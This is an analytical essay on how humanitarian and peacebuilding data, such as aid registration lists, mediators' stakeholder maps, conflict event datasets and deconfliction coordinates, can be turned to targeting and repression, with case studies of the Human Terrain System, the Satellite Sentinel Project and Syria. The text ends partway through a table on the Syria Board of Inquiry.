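# Dual use of humanitarian and peacebuilding analytics for targeting and repression

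## What are these data, and what makes them dual-use?

Aid agencies, peace mediators and conflict researchers gather detailed information about people and places in wars and disasters. They use it to track where violence is spreading and to decide who receives food, whom to invite to talks and which road a convoy should take. A government looking for dissidents or an armed group looking for its enemies may want the same information. This problem is usually called dual use, meaning that the same data, method or tool can serve both a protective purpose and a harmful one.

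Aid data are dual-use in the sense that they can be used to protect people or to harm them, whoever the user is. In export control, the term covers goods and software with both civilian and military applications, but that distinction fits aid data badly. A police force that uses the data to hunt dissidents is a civilian body, and an army may check a list of hospitals to avoid shelling them.

### Four kinds of material

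The most familiar kind is the registration list of people who receive aid. A family arrives at a camp, gives an aid worker its members' names and ages, the village it fled and a phone number, and gets a card for a monthly ration. UN agencies, charities and host governments all keep such lists. They use them to work out how much food to order and to stop one household from collecting twice while another goes without. Some lists also include biometric data. *PeaceTech Topic Map*, by Davletov, Kalkar and colleagues, describes agencies that use iris scans, fingerprints and facial recognition to confirm people's identities.

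Mediators and peacebuilding organisations make stakeholder maps, which are records of the people and groups in a conflict, their positions, influence and relations. A map of a dispute over grazing land might contain a militia commander, two elders who oppose him, and a trader whose sister married the commander and who still drinks tea with the elders. From this a mediator can see that the trader could carry a message between them. Some teams also use network analysis, which treats people or groups as points joined by ties, to find who connects the others. Conflict-prevention staff also talk to local informants and conflict parties over messaging apps, and Pauwels (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Capture Technologies in Violence and Conflict Prevention*, points out that this traffic generates metadata, meaning data about a communication rather than its content. Metadata on who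 called whom, and how often, gives a rough picture of relations even if the team never draws a map.

Event data are records of single incidents such as battles, protests or arrests, each with a date, place and actors. One row might record that police broke up a protest in a market town on 3 May and arrested four members of a teachers' union. Researchers and monitoring groups compile these records from news reports, local contacts and sometimes submissions from the public. The GovLab's *Selected Readings* (2026), a survey of recent literature by a research centre on data and governance, mentions the Kenyan platform Ushahidi, which collected reports of election violence from the public. These records help people see where violence is rising and preserve evidence of abuses.

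Aid agencies also record the coordinates of clinics, warehouses, shelters and water points, along with the routes of convoys. They do this for practical reasons, such as to avoid opening two clinics in one valley and none in the next. In wars, they also share these locations with the warring parties so that the parties will not attack them, a practice called humanitarian notification and formerly often called deconfliction. A field hospital might send its position to the air force that is bombing the district. The air force needs the exact location to avoid hitting the hospital, but could also use it to target the hospital.

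### Peace technology and its military neighbour

Much of this work is now called peace technology, or PeaceTech. Davletov and colleagues apply the term to any technology that can support peacekeeping, peacemaking, peacebuilding or peace enforcement, from radio to satellite imagery, and they judge most of it to be dual-use. The GovLab uses a narrower definition, in which technology counts only when people use it intentionally to save lives, prevent conflict or help a society recover. Under that definition, whether a drone is peace technology depends on its operator's intention, and nothing in the drone prevents another operator from using it for a different purpose.

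Peacekeepers and armies tend to buy similar equipment because their tasks overlap. Both want to know where violence is happening and who is behind it, to be warned of attacks, to get messages to local people, and to move supplies through territory that someone else controls. Pauwels lists drones, satellites, ground sensors and infrared imagery as technologies that UN peace operations adopted in the decade before 2020. Mediation teams follow digital maps that can show violent incidents, areas of control, troop positions and civilian movements, much the same information an officer would want when planning an offensive.

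*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026), a study of drone swarms in disaster response, argues that capabilities and categories, as well as equipment, move between humanitarian, policing, border and military settings. A system that maps floods may later support border surveillance, and one that identifies vulnerable people may later flag "suspicious" behaviour or easy targets. When an aid worker records that a household is headed by a woman living alone, or belongs to a minority that others have attacked before, the record helps aid reach that household first. Someone hostile who obtains the record can use it to find the people who are easiest to hurt. Transfers also happen in the other direction, as when police at home adopt tools and assumptions from a war abroad. Longo presents these as trajectories that designers should watch for, and does not predict that drone swarms will follow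 them.

*Structural dilemmas of PeaceTech* (Wählisch and Kufus, 2026) treats misuse as a structural problem rather than a series of accidents that better practice will end. Tools meant to empower communities, it argues, can enable surveillance when crowdsourced data expose vulnerable groups. This view seems right at least for notification and registration, where an attacker would want the same details that make the data useful to a protector. Artificial intelligence (AI) is also part of the field. The International Panel on the Information Environment, a scientific body, drew on about 600 publications for a 2025 review, summarised by The GovLab, and found that most uses of AI in peacebuilding were still at the pilot stage. It also warned that AI could enable surveillance.

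### Breaches, surveillance and mistakes

Dual use is a property that data have before anything happens to them, whereas a data breach is an event in which someone gains access without permission. Either can occur without the other. Thieves who break into a charity's systems for ransom may take nothing that would help anyone find a target, and a map that an agency published on purpose can help an attacker without a breach.

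Systems built for surveillance differ from humanitarian data in their aim. A security service compiles a database of protesters in order to find them, whereas using a ration list for that purpose goes against its makers' intentions. Some tools fall between these cases. Pauwels writes that crowd-analysis software has great potential for tracking epidemics but also raises the prospect of political surveillance of protests.

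Dual use also differs from simple error. A hungry family can drop off an aid list because a clerk mistyped a number, or a shell can hit a clinic because someone copied the coordinates wrongly. More accurate data would prevent those harms. Dual-use data mostly do harm because they are true, so greater accuracy makes them more dangerous.

### Why data without names can be sensitive

Privacy rules usually focus on data about individuals, but aid organisations have also had to consider data about groups. The Inter-Agency Standing Committee (IASC), which brings together the main UN and non-UN humanitarian organisations, defines personal data in its *Data Responsibility in Humanitarian Action* (2023) as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. All other data are non-personal, which covers facts about the setting, facts about aid organisations, and personal data that have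 since been anonymised. Non-personal data include what the guidance calls demographically identifiable information, which identifies groups by features such as ethnicity, religion, occupation or location.

Data can be sensitive without identifying anyone. IASC calls data sensitive if their disclosure, or access to them without proper authorisation, is likely to harm any person or group, or to damage an organisation's work or reputation. A survey which finds that nine in ten households in one valley speak a minority language identifies nobody, but it could show an attacker where to go. Such an attack would be a group harm, meaning harm to a community that data locate or describe without identifying any individual.

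The standard example is the location of a clinic. After an earthquake, an agency wants everyone to know it so that injured people and suppliers can get there. In a war, the same information can expose patients and staff to attack. Humanitarian Action, a website of the UN's humanitarian office, OCHA, uses this contrast to explain why non-personal data are harder to judge than personal data. The location data are the same in both cases, but the risk depends on who else is in the area and what they want.

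Most of the data that OCHA manages are non-personal, according to OCHA's Centre for Humanitarian Data in *Introducing the Working Draft of the OCHA Data Responsibility Guidelines*, which gives survey results and geospatial data as examples of data that can put people at risk without revealing who they are. In *What constitutes sensitive data generally and in the health sector specifically*, the Centre advises organisations that have no definition of sensitive data to treat as sensitive any data that may put individuals, groups or organisations at risk of harm in a particular context.

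### Six routes to misuse

Data that protect people in one set of hands can reach another set, or another purpose, in six ways.

1. *Theft.* An outsider copies the data without the holder's consent, usually over a network. Save the Children and Human Rights Watch both lost data in a 2020 attack on a supplier, and Humanitarian Action reports that many aid organisations struggle even to recognise when a cyber operation has hit them.
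2. *Seizure.* Soldiers or police take the laptop, the server or the whole office. A new regime may also inherit the systems of the government it overthrew.
3. *Official demand.* A government orders the holder to hand data over, under a law or as the price of visas and access. The agency can refuse, but refusal may end the programme, and then the people on the list lose their aid.
4. *Agreed sharing.* The holder passes data to a partner under an agreement, and the partner, or someone further along, uses them for something else. Aid organisations share a great deal because several of them serve the same families. In many crises they adopt an information sharing protocol, an agreement on which data are sensitive and how members may share each kind. The *Syria Information Sharing Protocol* (2025), for instance, strongly recommends that organisations consult their legal staff when they process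 or share personal data.
5. *Open publication.* The holder puts a map, dashboard or dataset online. Anyone may download it, and the holder will rarely learn who did.
6. *Reuse by the holder or its funder.* The data may never leave the building, but their purpose changes. A donor that paid for a registration list might ask the agency to compare it with a list of terrorism suspects. Pauwels suggests that governments and companies may see commercial and strategic openings in the behavioural data that UN agencies collect.

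These routes call for different defences. Encryption hinders theft, and also seizure if the keys are stored elsewhere, but it doesn't stop a ministry from obtaining data with a legal order or an agency from publishing too much. Checking permissions also misses some risks, because official demands, agreed sharing, publication and reuse can all be properly authorised. Data can also pass through more than one route, as when an agency shares a list with a ministry in good faith and an armed group captures the ministry a year later.

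### Four conditions for harm

If nearly all conflict data are dual-use, the label alone does little to distinguish dangerous datasets from harmless ones. A dataset leads to an attack or an arrest only when four further conditions are met.

1. The data point to someone: a person, a household, a site or a group.
2. A hostile actor obtains them, by one or more of the six routes.
3. That actor can act on them. It has police, troops, aircraft or courts within reach, and the data are still current when it moves.
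4. The data add to what it already knew.

All four conditions must hold for harm to occur, so harm can be no more likely than the least likely condition. Anyone protecting data therefore needs to break only one. An agency can blur locations so that they no longer identify a particular house, or delay publication until long after a convoy has arrived.

The first condition is broader than it seems, because data can identify the person who supplied them as well as the person they describe. *Data for Peacebuilding and Prevention Ecosystem Mapping* (Panic, 2020) raises the possibility of physical threats against sources of data and information. For example, an event record of a killing that only one family could have seen points to that family, even if it leaves out identifying details.

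People tend to forget the fourth condition, that the data must add to what a hostile party already knows. A large hospital with a red cross on its roof is visible from the air, so its coordinates may add little to what an air force knows, while the coordinates of a clinic that doctors have hidden in a basement could add a lot. Likewise, a government with a civil registry and an informant in every village may learn nothing from a ration list that would be very useful to a militia new to the district. Proof that a list leaked establishes the second condition but not the fourth. A later attack on someone on the list doesn't establish the fourth either, since the attackers may have known the name already.

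If people believe that the police will see the registration list, some will not register and will go without food, even if the police never see it. IASC notes that the sensitivity of data may change over time. For example, an agency that collected names under a tolerant government may still hold them when a hostile one takes over.

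## How can a stakeholder map serve as a target list?

A stakeholder map shows who matters in a conflict, whom they listen to and what they want. It therefore ranks people, unlike a ration list, which treats every household more or less alike. A mediator uses the ranking to decide whom to approach first, but someone who wants to wreck the talks or break up an opposition movement could use it to decide whom to remove first.

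### How a mediation team builds a map

Stakeholder mapping usually starts with a narrow question, such as who could stop the fighting over one stretch of grazing land. The team reads existing writing on the dispute, then interviews people who know it, perhaps elders, traders, officials and former fighters. They ask who has a say, who talks to whom and who has fallen out. Each interview produces more names, and the team continues until new interviews add few.

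The team uses its notes to list the actors, some of them groups, such as a herders' association, and others named individuals. It then records the ties between them, which may be kinship, command, money, friendship or regular conversation. A careful team notes the kind of tie, because relatives may not take orders from each other or even speak. Finally, the team scores each actor, for example rating influence from 1 to 5 and attitude to a settlement from −2 (will fight it) to +2 (will work for it). These scores are judgements, and two analysts with the same notes could easily differ by a point.

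The team uses the scores to sort its list. Someone with an influence of 5 and an attitude of −2 could cause a deal to fail, so the mediator looks for a person this opponent trusts. Someone with an influence of 4 and an attitude of +1 may be worth a visit this week.

The attitude scores can be more dangerous than the names. Everyone in the district knows who commands the militia, so his entry on the map adds little to what an enemy knows. But the map may also record that his deputy would accept a ceasefire, which the deputy told a mediator in confidence. If the map leaks, the deputy's own commander is the person most likely to hurt him. Replacing the deputy's name with "a senior figure in the militia" hardly helps if the militia has only three senior figures, so the map is sensitive even without names.

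### Degree and betweenness

Some teams also calculate who is central to the network. The simplest measure is degree, the number of ties a person has. Another is betweenness, the number of shortest paths between other people in the network that run through a given person. The shortest path between two people is the one with the fewest ties. Where two people have several equally short paths between them, each path counts as a fraction. The betweenness of a person $v$ is

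$$b(v)=\sum_{s<t}\frac{\sigma_{st}(v)}{\sigma_{st}}$$

where $s$ and $t$ are two other people, $\sigma_{st}$ is the number of shortest paths between them, and $\sigma_{st}(v)$ is the number of those paths that pass through $v$. The sum counts each pair once. In a network of $n$ people there are $(n-1)(n-2)/2$ pairs that leave out $v$, so that is the highest score anyone can have.

In an invented network of seven people, A, B and C live in an upstream village and all know each other. E, F and G live downstream and also all know each other. D is a vet who treats cattle in both places but knows only C and E.

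| Person | Degree | Betweenness (out of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2 each | 0 each |
| C | 3 | 8 |
| D | 2 | 9 |
| E | 3 | 8 |
| F and G | 2 each | 0 each |

The six people other than D form 15 pairs. In nine of those pairs, one person is upstream and the other downstream, so every path between them runs through D. The people in the other six pairs know each other directly. C scores 8 because A and B both need C to reach D, E, F and G. A and B have as many ties as D, but nobody needs them to reach anyone else.

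Without D, the two villages lose contact. A mediator who wants a message to pass between them would invite D to the talks, and a hostile actor who wants to keep them apart would use the same calculation to choose D for detention. Using degree alone, both would have chosen C and E.

Software can do this arithmetic instantly, but finding out who knows whom is harder. The mediator's interviews supply that information, although language models can now extract some ties from text. Everybody in a network of seven already knows that the vet is the link, but in a region with several hundred actors, probably no single person knows all the links, so a hostile actor could learn a good deal from a finished map.

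### An army that made its own maps

The US Army built something very like stakeholder maps in Iraq and Afghanistan through its Human Terrain System, which placed small teams that included civilian social scientists with combat brigades to study the local population. Kipp, Grau and colleagues (2006) set out the programme's design in an army journal. They used "human terrain" to mean the population living where an army fights, including its society, culture, economy and politics. They argued that the army had gone into both wars without understanding those people, and that each new unit had to learn about them from scratch.

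The first team arrived in Khost, in eastern Afghanistan, in February 2007. The programme grew to 31 teams and cost as much as $800 million over seven years, according to *Human Terrain at the Crossroads* (Price, 2017). It shows what a military wants to record about local leaders, and how hard it is to control the record afterwards. It cannot show how often armed actors get hold of a mediator's map, because the army gathered this information for its own use.

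In the original design, each team would keep a database with hundreds of categories, including "key regional personalities" and the links between clans and families, and hand it to the next unit. The software would regularly copy data to a larger archive for the rest of the military and other government agencies. The planners also meant to give the databases eventually to the new governments of Iraq and Afghanistan, which would make them available to whoever might control those governments later. *Cultural Understanding in Counterinsurgency* (Fawcett, 2009) quotes the programme's concept document, which lists "authority figures" among the things to record. The document specifies open, unclassified sources and requires each piece of information to include a place, a time and its relations to others so that staff could map it.

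Some of what the teams produced would be familiar to a mediator. *Mapping the Human Terrain in Afghanistan* (Golinghorst 2010) summarises a method that a brigade commander and members of his team described in a 2010 publication. The method combined a map of tribal territory, cards on individual tribal leaders in the style of baseball cards, charts of the leaders' social networks, and a database that matched leaders to areas and contact details.

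*The Human Terrain System in Northeast Baghdad* (Pierce and Kerr, 2012) is an account of one team's daily work by a former team leader and the team's senior social scientist. In 2008 the team had to identify influential people in three districts, including Sadr City, and arrange meetings with them. It met the district and neighbourhood councils every week and sometimes every day, and it also met tribal sheikhs, local officials and police. During Ramadan it helped bring dozens of these people together with American officers at six evening meals. It also wrote up what it learned in as many as two dozen classified reports a week. The same list of influential people could therefore be used both to invite them to meals and to compile classified files.

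People who dealt with the team were at risk regardless of what happened to its files. In June 2008, a bomb in the Sadr City council building killed Nicole Suveges, one of the team's social scientists, along with soldiers, State Department officers and Iraqi citizens.

Accounts differ on who could see the data. *Mapping Afghanistan's Human Terrain* (Case, 2010), an article by an army journalist, reports that the information went to a research centre at Fort Leavenworth in Kansas, where other agencies and academics could obtain it through a freedom of information request. Price describes a much more closed system, in which almost everything was marked "For Official Use Only" and much of it was secret. The two accounts are compatible, since a right to request a document doesn't guarantee its release. In practice, an Afghan elder had little chance of reading or correcting his own card.

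Inside the military, the data could travel more easily. *The Human Terrain System* (Sims, 2015), published by the US Army War College, reports the anthropologist Robert Albro's concern that the teams' data would end up on a shared system such as SIPRNet, the US military's network for secret material. People the original researcher had never met could then use the data for any purpose.

### Did anyone use the data for targeting?

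On 31 October 2007 the Executive Board of the American Anthropological Association (2007) issued a statement disapproving of the programme. One concern was consent, because a villager may not feel free to refuse a researcher who arrives with soldiers. Another was that commanders could use the teams' information to select "specific populations as targets of U.S. military operations", which would break the association's rule against harming the people anthropologists study. The Board relied on public information and on advice from a commission that was then examining anthropologists' work with the military and intelligence services but had not studied the programme systematically.

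Four days later, the commission declined to oppose work with the military as such in the American Anthropological Association's *Final Report* (2007). It concluded that some kinds of engagement would violate the association's code of ethics, while others could be preferable to staying away. The commission became much more critical after spending two more years looking at the Human Terrain System and related programmes. Its 2009 report, which Golinghorst quotes, concluded that the programme "can no longer be considered a legitimate professional exercise of anthropology". According to the website of the documentary film Human Terrain, the commission recommended that the association warn job seekers that the work was incompatible with the discipline's ethics. The blog Circling the Lion's Den (2009) noted that the commission was also worried that such programmes were becoming an established part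 of the military.

Critics also had Vietnam in mind. Kipp and colleagues had named CORDS, a Vietnam War programme, as a main inspiration and praised its detailed reporting on villages. CORDS also included the Phoenix Program, in which South Vietnamese officials and American advisers kept files on suspected members of the communist underground and captured or killed many of them. Analysts began to put the names into a computer in 1967. By 1972 Phoenix had killed more than 26,000 people, some of them civilians. Phoenix is an alarming precedent for lists of people, but a weaker one for the misuse of research, because it compiled its files to find suspects from the start.

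The Human Terrain System's defenders replied that its work served a different purpose. Case writes that analysts' work "is not used for targeting". According to Sims, Montgomery McFate, an anthropologist and one of the programme's founders, told trainees that their job was not to collect information for lethal targeting. McFate also argued that researchers could protect the people they interviewed by keeping notes and interviewees' names from commanders. The exception was public figures whom the unit already knew, since withholding a sheikh's name from a commander who had met him would serve no purpose.

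The argument for an exception for public figures has some merit, because a commander learns nothing new from a name he already has. But a map of influential people consists mostly of public figures, so the exception covers much of the map. A commander who knows a sheikh's name may still not know whom the sheikh trusts or what he says in private.

Outside checks were weak in the early years. American rules normally require a review board to approve research that poses more than minimal risk to the people studied. McFate judged that the first teams fell under an exemption, and army lawyers eventually agreed. Sims reports that the programme was participating fully in the army's review process by November 2013, less than a year before it closed. The trainees argued over whether to pass on information that could save American lives but put its source in danger.

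There is good evidence that the teams' information reached intelligence staff. One former member told Sims that the teams exchanged information with intelligence, and in 2011 the programme's leaders made clear that it was an intelligence asset. Some officials in Washington had wanted it to be one from the start. Pentagon budget papers listed exposing the networks behind roadside bombs as one purpose of the mapping software. In February 2007 a senior Pentagon official said in a presentation that mapping the human terrain "enables the entire kill chain", the military's term for the steps from finding a target to striking it.

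The fear of targeting with the teams' data is well founded, but none of this evidence shows that soldiers killed or detained a particular person because of a team's report. The presentation shows what an official hoped the data would do. The Board's statement describes what could happen and cites no strike or arrest.

The army's denial doesn't settle the matter either. A team can vouch for why it collected a name, but not for how another reader of a classified network uses it a year later. Because so much of the material was secret, outsiders would have had trouble detecting any such use.

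The programme may also have prevented some violence. Price cites four interview-based studies in which commanders credited the teams with reducing the use of force, though he concedes that such contributions are hard to quantify. Case describes a smaller benefit. In April 2010, after armoured vehicles had ploughed through farmland near Bagram airfield, a team member spent an hour talking to the landowners in their own language and assured them they would be compensated.

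The programme closed in September 2014, which Price attributes to tight budgets and years of criticism from journalists, anthropologists and members of Congress. Its mapping software had been a failure, too cumbersome to use and unable to connect to the army's main intelligence system. But in 2017 a contractor was still looking after the library of the programme's reports. An Afghan who talked to a team in 2009 could hardly have known who would hold the notes in 2017.

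### How a network map goes wrong

Most dual-use data are dangerous because they are accurate, but network maps can also do harm when they are wrong. Someone who trusts a false connection on the map may target a person with no part in the conflict.

Many false patterns come from the way a team gathers its data. People who give long interviews name many contacts, so the map shows them with many ties. Someone equally well connected who never met the team may have one tie on the map or none. The Baghdad team produced 80 percent of its brigade's reports on civil engagement, and it saw councillors far more often than it saw local officials or police. A network drawn from those reports would probably show councillors at the centre, partly because the team spent so much time in council meetings, and people who avoided Americans would barely appear.

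Betweenness is very sensitive to mistakes like these. Suppose B and F in the seven-person example are cousins who speak on the phone every week, but neither mentioned it. Adding that one tie lowers D's betweenness from 9 to 2. B and F rise from 0 to 4 each, the highest scores in the network, while C and E drop to 2.5. The villages no longer depend on D. A mediator who relied on the incomplete map would have made a minor mistake by giving the wrong person a seat at the talks. A security service that relied on it would have locked up a vet without cutting off contact between the villages.

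Recording a tie that doesn't exist can distort the ranking just as badly. If A and G attend the same workshop and someone records them as acquaintances, D's score again falls to 2.

Family ties are easy to establish but can be misread easily, because relatives may share a loyalty or be on opposite sides of a land feud. Drawing on *My Cousin's Enemy is My Friend*, a 2009 paper on Pashtun society from the Human Terrain System's own research centre, Golinghorst warns that tribes in Afghanistan work differently from tribes in Iraq, and that outsiders should not overestimate a tribe's power to direct its members. An analyst who treats kinship as allegiance will mark every cousin of an insurgent as a likely supporter, even one who informed on him.

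A correct tie can still mislead an analyst who doesn't know the reason for it. Pierce and Kerr explain that the brigade in Baghdad released some insurgents early into the custody of their tribe's sheikh, partly to raise the sheikhs' standing. If a sheikh had vouched for ten such men, a link chart would show him with ties to ten insurgents, and a new analyst unaware of the arrangement might take him for their commander, even though he was helping the Americans.

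This kind of mistake is especially dangerous for go-betweens. Analysts call people with high betweenness "central", which can make them sound like leaders, but D leads nobody in either village. Betweenness measures a person's position on the paths between other people, and the basic formula treats a tie of command the same as a casual acquaintance. Interpreters, nurses, traders, aid workers and mediators can all score highly because their work takes them to both sides. If a security service drew a network from a mediation team's phone records, it would find the mediator in the middle, in contact with every armed group in the area.

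A team can guard against some of these errors by recording what each tie consists of, who reported it and when. But those notes also make the map more dangerous if it leaks, since they identify the people who talked. Storing the notes separately can reduce that danger, though anyone who then obtains only the map is more likely to misread it.

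## What do maps of events and aid sites tell an armed actor?

People who make event data and aid-site maps usually want others to see their work, whereas a mediation team tries to keep its stakeholder map private. Researchers publish event data for anyone to download, and aid agencies send hospital coordinates to the air forces that might otherwise bomb the hospitals. An armed actor can often get this material without stealing it, so the danger depends on how exact and how old it is, and how much of it the actor already knew.

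### How an incident becomes a row

In the earlier example, teachers protest on 3 May, and a regional newspaper covers the protest the next day. A coder, who turns reports into data, reads the article and checks that the protest fits the project's definitions and that no colleague has already entered it. The coder then fills in a row like this invented one.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date | 3 May, exact day known |
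| Event type | Protest, with police intervention |
| Actors | Teachers' union; police |
| Coordinates | Centre of the market town |
| Location precision | Town known |
| Deaths | 0 |
| Source | Regional newspaper |
| Notes | Police arrested four people outside the education office |

The coordinates mark the middle of the town because the article didn't name the street. If the article had mentioned only "the north of the province", the coder might have entered the coordinates of the largest town there and given the row the code for the least precise locations. Someone who plots the points and ignores the codes would see a protest in a town where it may not have happened.

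Conflict researchers often use the Armed Conflict Location & Event Data Project (ACLED), the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) and GDELT, a database that software compiles from the world's news.

| | ACLED | UCDP | GDELT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who codes | Mostly people | Mostly people | Software |
| What counts | Political violence and protest | Organised violence that kills someone | Many kinds of event in the news |
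| New data | Weekly | Monthly, preliminary | Every 15 minutes |
| Location precision | Three levels, from a named town to a wider region | Seven levels, from an exact place to a whole country or international waters | Type of place the software matched, such as a city or a country |
| Terms | Registration and terms of use | Open licence, with credit | Free use, with credit |

The teachers' protest would appear in ACLED and probably in GDELT, but not in UCDP, because nobody died. The terms of use restrain only people who intend to obey them, because a security service can register under another name or get a copy from someone who already has one. A publisher has more control over what it leaves out of a row and when it releases the row than over who gets the data.

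### How exact and how old

Public event data are much less precise than their coordinates suggest. *Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data* (Razakason, Racek and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2015 study by Nils Weidmann, who compared UCDP's records of incidents in Afghanistan with the US military's own reports. The public data captured the pattern across districts reasonably well but were much less accurate at finer scales, particularly in remote or very insecure areas, where news reports often named only a district or province. Weidmann used the military's reports as the benchmark, and an army that took part in a firefight generally knows where it happened better than a coder who reads about it afterwards.

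The data are also late. Razakason and colleagues downloaded ACLED's data every Sunday from 30 June 2024 to 1 June 2025 and noted when each African event first appeared. More than half appeared within two weeks, but many took far longer. The first download contained 445 events for the week of 17 June 2024, about half of the 870 listed for that week by late December.

After the researchers allowed for differences between countries, protests tended to appear in the data soonest, perhaps because organisers look for publicity. Battles and attacks on civilians took longest. Deadlier events also appeared sooner. The estimates imply that, compared with an event in a closed autocracy, an event still missing from the data was roughly a fifth more likely to appear in any given week if it had happened in a democracy, and roughly a fifth less likely if it had happened in an electoral autocracy, where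 elections are held but are not free and fair. Delays varied greatly between countries. In Cameroon, the chance of an event appearing peaked about 13 weeks after it happened.

A two-week delay makes a row almost useless to someone who wants to attack a convoy, but it does little to protect a protest organiser, who will probably still live at the same address three months later.

### What a row adds to a police file

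The police who arrested the four teachers already have their names, so they learn nothing new from a public row that mentions "four people". The same is probably true of most rows about places that a government polices closely. The row about the teachers could be more useful to a reader without police files.

Many rows together can also reveal a pattern that police in any one town would not see. If branches of the same union protest in twelve towns over a month, the order of the protests may suggest where the campaign began. A security ministry could work this out from its own police reports, but only if someone collected them from all twelve towns.

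The source and notes fields can be more dangerous than the coordinates, because they can point to a witness. If a row about a beating inside a police station credits "a local human rights group" in a town with only one, the police learn that the group has a witness and may be able to guess who it is.

The risk to an organiser depends largely on what was public beforehand. If a union advertised the protest on posters, recording that it called the protest exposes nobody. But if a teacher organised it anonymously through a messaging group and a local contact gave the coder her name, recording that name would expose her. A date, a place and an occupation can sometimes identify someone even without a name.

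Armed groups also read the original posts and articles. Columbia Journalism Review describes a video in which an officer of Sudan's Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary force at war with the army, confronts a Sudanese journalist over Facebook posts that called the group a "militia". The officer needed only the journalist's public posts, so leaving a report out of a dataset offers its author little protection if the original stays online under their name.

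### Maps built from public reports

Crisis maps can show an incident within minutes. Ushahidi, a Kenyan platform that began during the election violence of 2007–08, maps reports that people send by text message or email. The public sees a point on the map, but whoever runs the platform may also hold the sender's phone number, which is usually more dangerous than the point.

Some systems send reports directly to the state. Kelly (2019), in *Uses of digital technologies in managing and preventing conflict*, describes Uchaguzi, a Kenyan system that receives text messages about violence, verifies them and sends them to the authorities. This makes sense if the police will stop the violence, but someone who saw the police commit it has good reason to stay silent. Kelly also describes a UN Development Programme project in Sudan that gathered people's views of local threats at community workshops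 and put them on a digital map. Government officials ran the workshops, so they heard these views directly. The government was itself a party to several conflicts in the country, which made it the most likely to misuse the information.

Kelly repeats a 2014 list of the risks of digital tools in aid work from OCHA, the UN's humanitarian office, which includes surveillance for targeting. Actual cases are harder to find. Global Brief's *Crisis Mapping Needs an Ethical Compass* (2012), an essay by people who worked on satellite monitoring in Sudan, warns that even a map of food distribution points or clinics can attract armed groups. Its example is the Pakistani Taliban's threat to attack foreign aid workers after the 2010 floods. The essay doesn't establish that the Taliban consulted a map, and foreigners distributing food after a flood are easy to find without one. In the essay's stronger example,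 from Syria, the harm came from video rather than a map. Intelligence teams matched faces in protest footage to names, and the protesters "paid a brutal price".

### The Satellite Sentinel Project

Commercial satellites let outsiders watch places that journalists and aid workers cannot enter. In December 2010 the Satellite Sentinel Project, with funding from the actor George Clooney and the charity Not On Our Watch, began watching the border between Sudan and the future South Sudan. The company DigitalGlobe supplied the images, and analysts at the Harvard Humanitarian Initiative compared them with reports from the ground tagged with a time and place. The analysts looked for signs of coming attacks on civilians, such as heavy transporters that could carry tanks.

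The project wanted people in danger to see its findings, so at first it released reports at about 7 a.m. East African time. But the warring parties could read the reports too. In *While We Watched* (Raymond, Davies and colleagues, 2013), the project's former staff assess its first 18 months and acknowledge that, as they moved from documenting attacks to predicting them, they had to weigh the unintended consequences of publishing.

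The Satellite Sentinel Project's *Chokepoint* (2012) shows what those parties could learn. It described a Sudanese army base in the town of Toroge, on the main route by which civilians were fleeing to a refugee camp in South Sudan. It estimated the force there at a battalion or more and listed 80 to 90 tent-like structures, infantry fighting vehicles, artillery and what appeared to be main battle tanks. Refugees would want to know that soldiers controlled the road, but the details of the army's weapons might have been of more interest to the rebels of SPLA-North, who were fighting the army in the area.

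Sudan's army accused the project of helping those rebels, according to ReliefWeb's *Satellite Images Show Artillery Barrage in S. Kordofan*. Nathaniel Raymond, who ran the analysis at Harvard, denied this and said the project gave information to neither side, published no GPS coordinates and showed army positions only where they threatened civilians. Leaving out the coordinates can't have hidden much from local fighters, since the report named the town and the road. But sources on the ground had told the project that fighting around Toroge had been going on for about two days, so the rebels there would already have known that the army had arrived, though they may not have known what was inside the base.

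Raymond and colleagues do not report that any armed group gained an advantage from the project's work. Privacy International's *Satellite system for detecting human rights abuses may also provide help to attackers*, a summary of a 2013 magazine feature, raises only the possibility that such reports help attackers refine their plans. The army's accusation is not proof either, because the army had an obvious interest in discrediting people who were photographing its bases.

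There is better evidence that the army itself learned from the reports. According to Global Brief, Sudanese forces tried to camouflage or cover their vehicles soon after the project revealed their positions. In 2011, helicopter gunships left an airbase within three hours of one report's release. They may have had another reason to leave, but the government denounced the project twice that day, so it was paying attention. From each report, the army could learn which of its activities were visible from orbit and needed to be hidden better.

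The project's staff had hoped it would change the behaviour of armed groups or foreign governments, but they found no evidence that it had. In *The Myth of ICT's Protective Effect in Mass Atrocity Response*, Sandvik and Raymond (2017) reached a similar conclusion about monitoring technology in general, and argued that it may expose civilians to new risks.

The problem has returned in Sudan's current war. Raymond's group, now at Yale, reported on the siege of El Fasher in Darfur. *In Sudan, satellite images uncover atrocities in El-Fasher*, a November 2025 news report, describes the group's work as a reference for following territorial advances. Commanders also want to know who holds which part of a city. In The Record's *Tracking atrocities in Sudan*, a 2023 interview, Raymond described a constant responsibility to let the fighters know they are being watched without giving them an intelligence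 advantage. He still had no way to measure whether the monitoring protected anyone.

### How notification worked in Syria

Humanitarian notification deliberately gives armed actors the exact locations of aid sites and convoys. In 2014 OCHA set up a voluntary system for this in Syria. Participating aid organisations sent OCHA the coordinates of their clinics, schools, offices and convoys, declared that the information was correct and agreed to let OCHA share it.

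OCHA passed on the coordinates without checking or changing them. Its guidance named the US-led coalition, Russia and Turkey as recipients. It also informed Russia and the United States, as chairs of an international group on Syria, for political visibility. It did not write to the Syrian government, because it expected Russia to pass the information on, and it did not inform the armed opposition.

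Hospitals on the list kept getting hit. Human Rights Watch (2019) reported that many organisations, among them Médecins Sans Frontières, had stopped sharing coordinates, and that the UN's humanitarian chief, Mark Lowcock, had asked Russia what it did with the coordinates and received no answer. After ten members of the Security Council protested, the UN Secretary-General announced a Board of Inquiry on 1 August 2019.

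The Board looked only at incidents in north-west Syria after September 2018, when Russia and Turkey had signed an agreement to stabilise the area, and it made no legal findings. Syria's government did not respond to the Board's requests to visit the sites (UN News, 2020), so the Board relied on witnesses, UN bodies, charities and satellite images. It started with seven incidents but dropped one involving a hospital that was neither on the list nor supported by the UN.

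The Secretary-General published a summary of its report on 6 April 2020. Hamza's teaching case *Syria, Deconfliction of Humanitarian Facilities*, on the International Committee of the Red Cross website, reproduces much of the summary, including how the coordinates of four sites were passed on.

| Site and date of attack (2019) | When OCHA sent the coordinates, and to whom | Harm | Who the Board thought was responsible |
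|---|---|---|---|
| Rakaya health centre, 3 May | January 2019, Russia only | Centre badly damaged and closed | "Highly probable": Syrian government |
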